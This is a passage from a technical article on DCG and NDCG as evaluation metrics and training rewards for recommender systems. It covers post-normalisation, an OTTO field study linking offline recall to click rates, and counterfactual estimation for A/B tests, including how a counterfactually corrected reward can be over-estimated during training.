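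That study adds that the error doesn't affect comparisons between models if the whole data set shares one ideal value, because every model's DCG is then divided by the same number. If each session has its own ideal value, the error varies between sessions, and those with the noisiest responses tend to lose the most weight. Sessions without any response have an ideal value of zero. If the program leaves them out, a policy can get fewer responses in total without lowering its average NDCG.

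A developer who wants a score with a maximum of 1 can divide the total DCG over all contexts by the total ideal DCG, instead of normalising each context before averaging. Jeunen and colleagues call this post-normalisation, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) defines the same measure as "micro-nDCG". In the two-context example, the ideal total is 3.5. Always showing A gives a total of 2.0 and a score of 0.57, while always showing B gives a total of 2.5 and a score of 0.71. The order now agrees with average DCG. Jeunen and colleagues still advise against post-normalisation when the ideal has to come from logged responses.

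Raw DCG is a suitable training reward if the goal is to get as many responses as possible and the five assumptions roughly hold. NDCG is a better fit if the goal is to serve each context about equally well relative to what was possible. It also keeps rewards in a fixed range, so a single session with many responses can't dominate an update.

### Later work

Nobody seems to have repeated the ShareChat comparison on another platform. The closest field study is *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025), conducted with the German online shop OTTO. Wilm and Normann trained one model with an adjustable balance between clicks and orders, then tested five settings for two weeks, each on a different randomly chosen group of users. The groups saw about 26.5 million recommendations in total.

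The groups used the site at the same time, so the policies could be compared directly, without differences between days affecting the result. The study did not test DCG or NDCG. Its main metric was recall, the share of the items users clicked next that were in the model's top 20, whatever their order. A 1% rise in recall went with a 0.9% rise in the click rate, so on this site a metric computed from logged data predicted user behaviour. The statistics use millions of observations but only five values of each metric, all from versions of one model.

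Higher recall also coincided with a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to an order, although unit sales rose overall. A metric can only predict the kind of response it is computed from. A policy trained on clicks at OTTO would have sent more people to products they didn't buy, and a policy trained on likes or completed videos has the same limitation.

*Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) builds on the derivation of DCG as expected response to estimate the difference between two ranking policies during an A/B test. Its method gives more weight to items that the two policies expose differently. In simulations with 100 items and 25 places, the estimate was much more precise than an ordinary comparison of the two groups when the policies were similar. As the policies grew apart, the basic version became noisier than the ordinary comparison, but subtracting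 a baseline for each rank corrected this.

Training makes this problem worse because it moves the policy away from the one that produced the logs. Suppose the discount is 1/r and a user happened to like a video at rank 50. Putting that video first earns a credit of 50 likes. The credit is fair on average, since most videos at rank 50 get no response, but a policy that can memorise its training sessions would learn to put first the videos that happened to be liked. Its estimated reward would be enormous, but new users would respond no more than before. A cap on the correction limits the damage, but it also undervalues good videos that the old policy ranked low. The error would show up in fresh logs from the new policy, so a platform that trains on such an estimate still needs an A/B test before it trusts the result.
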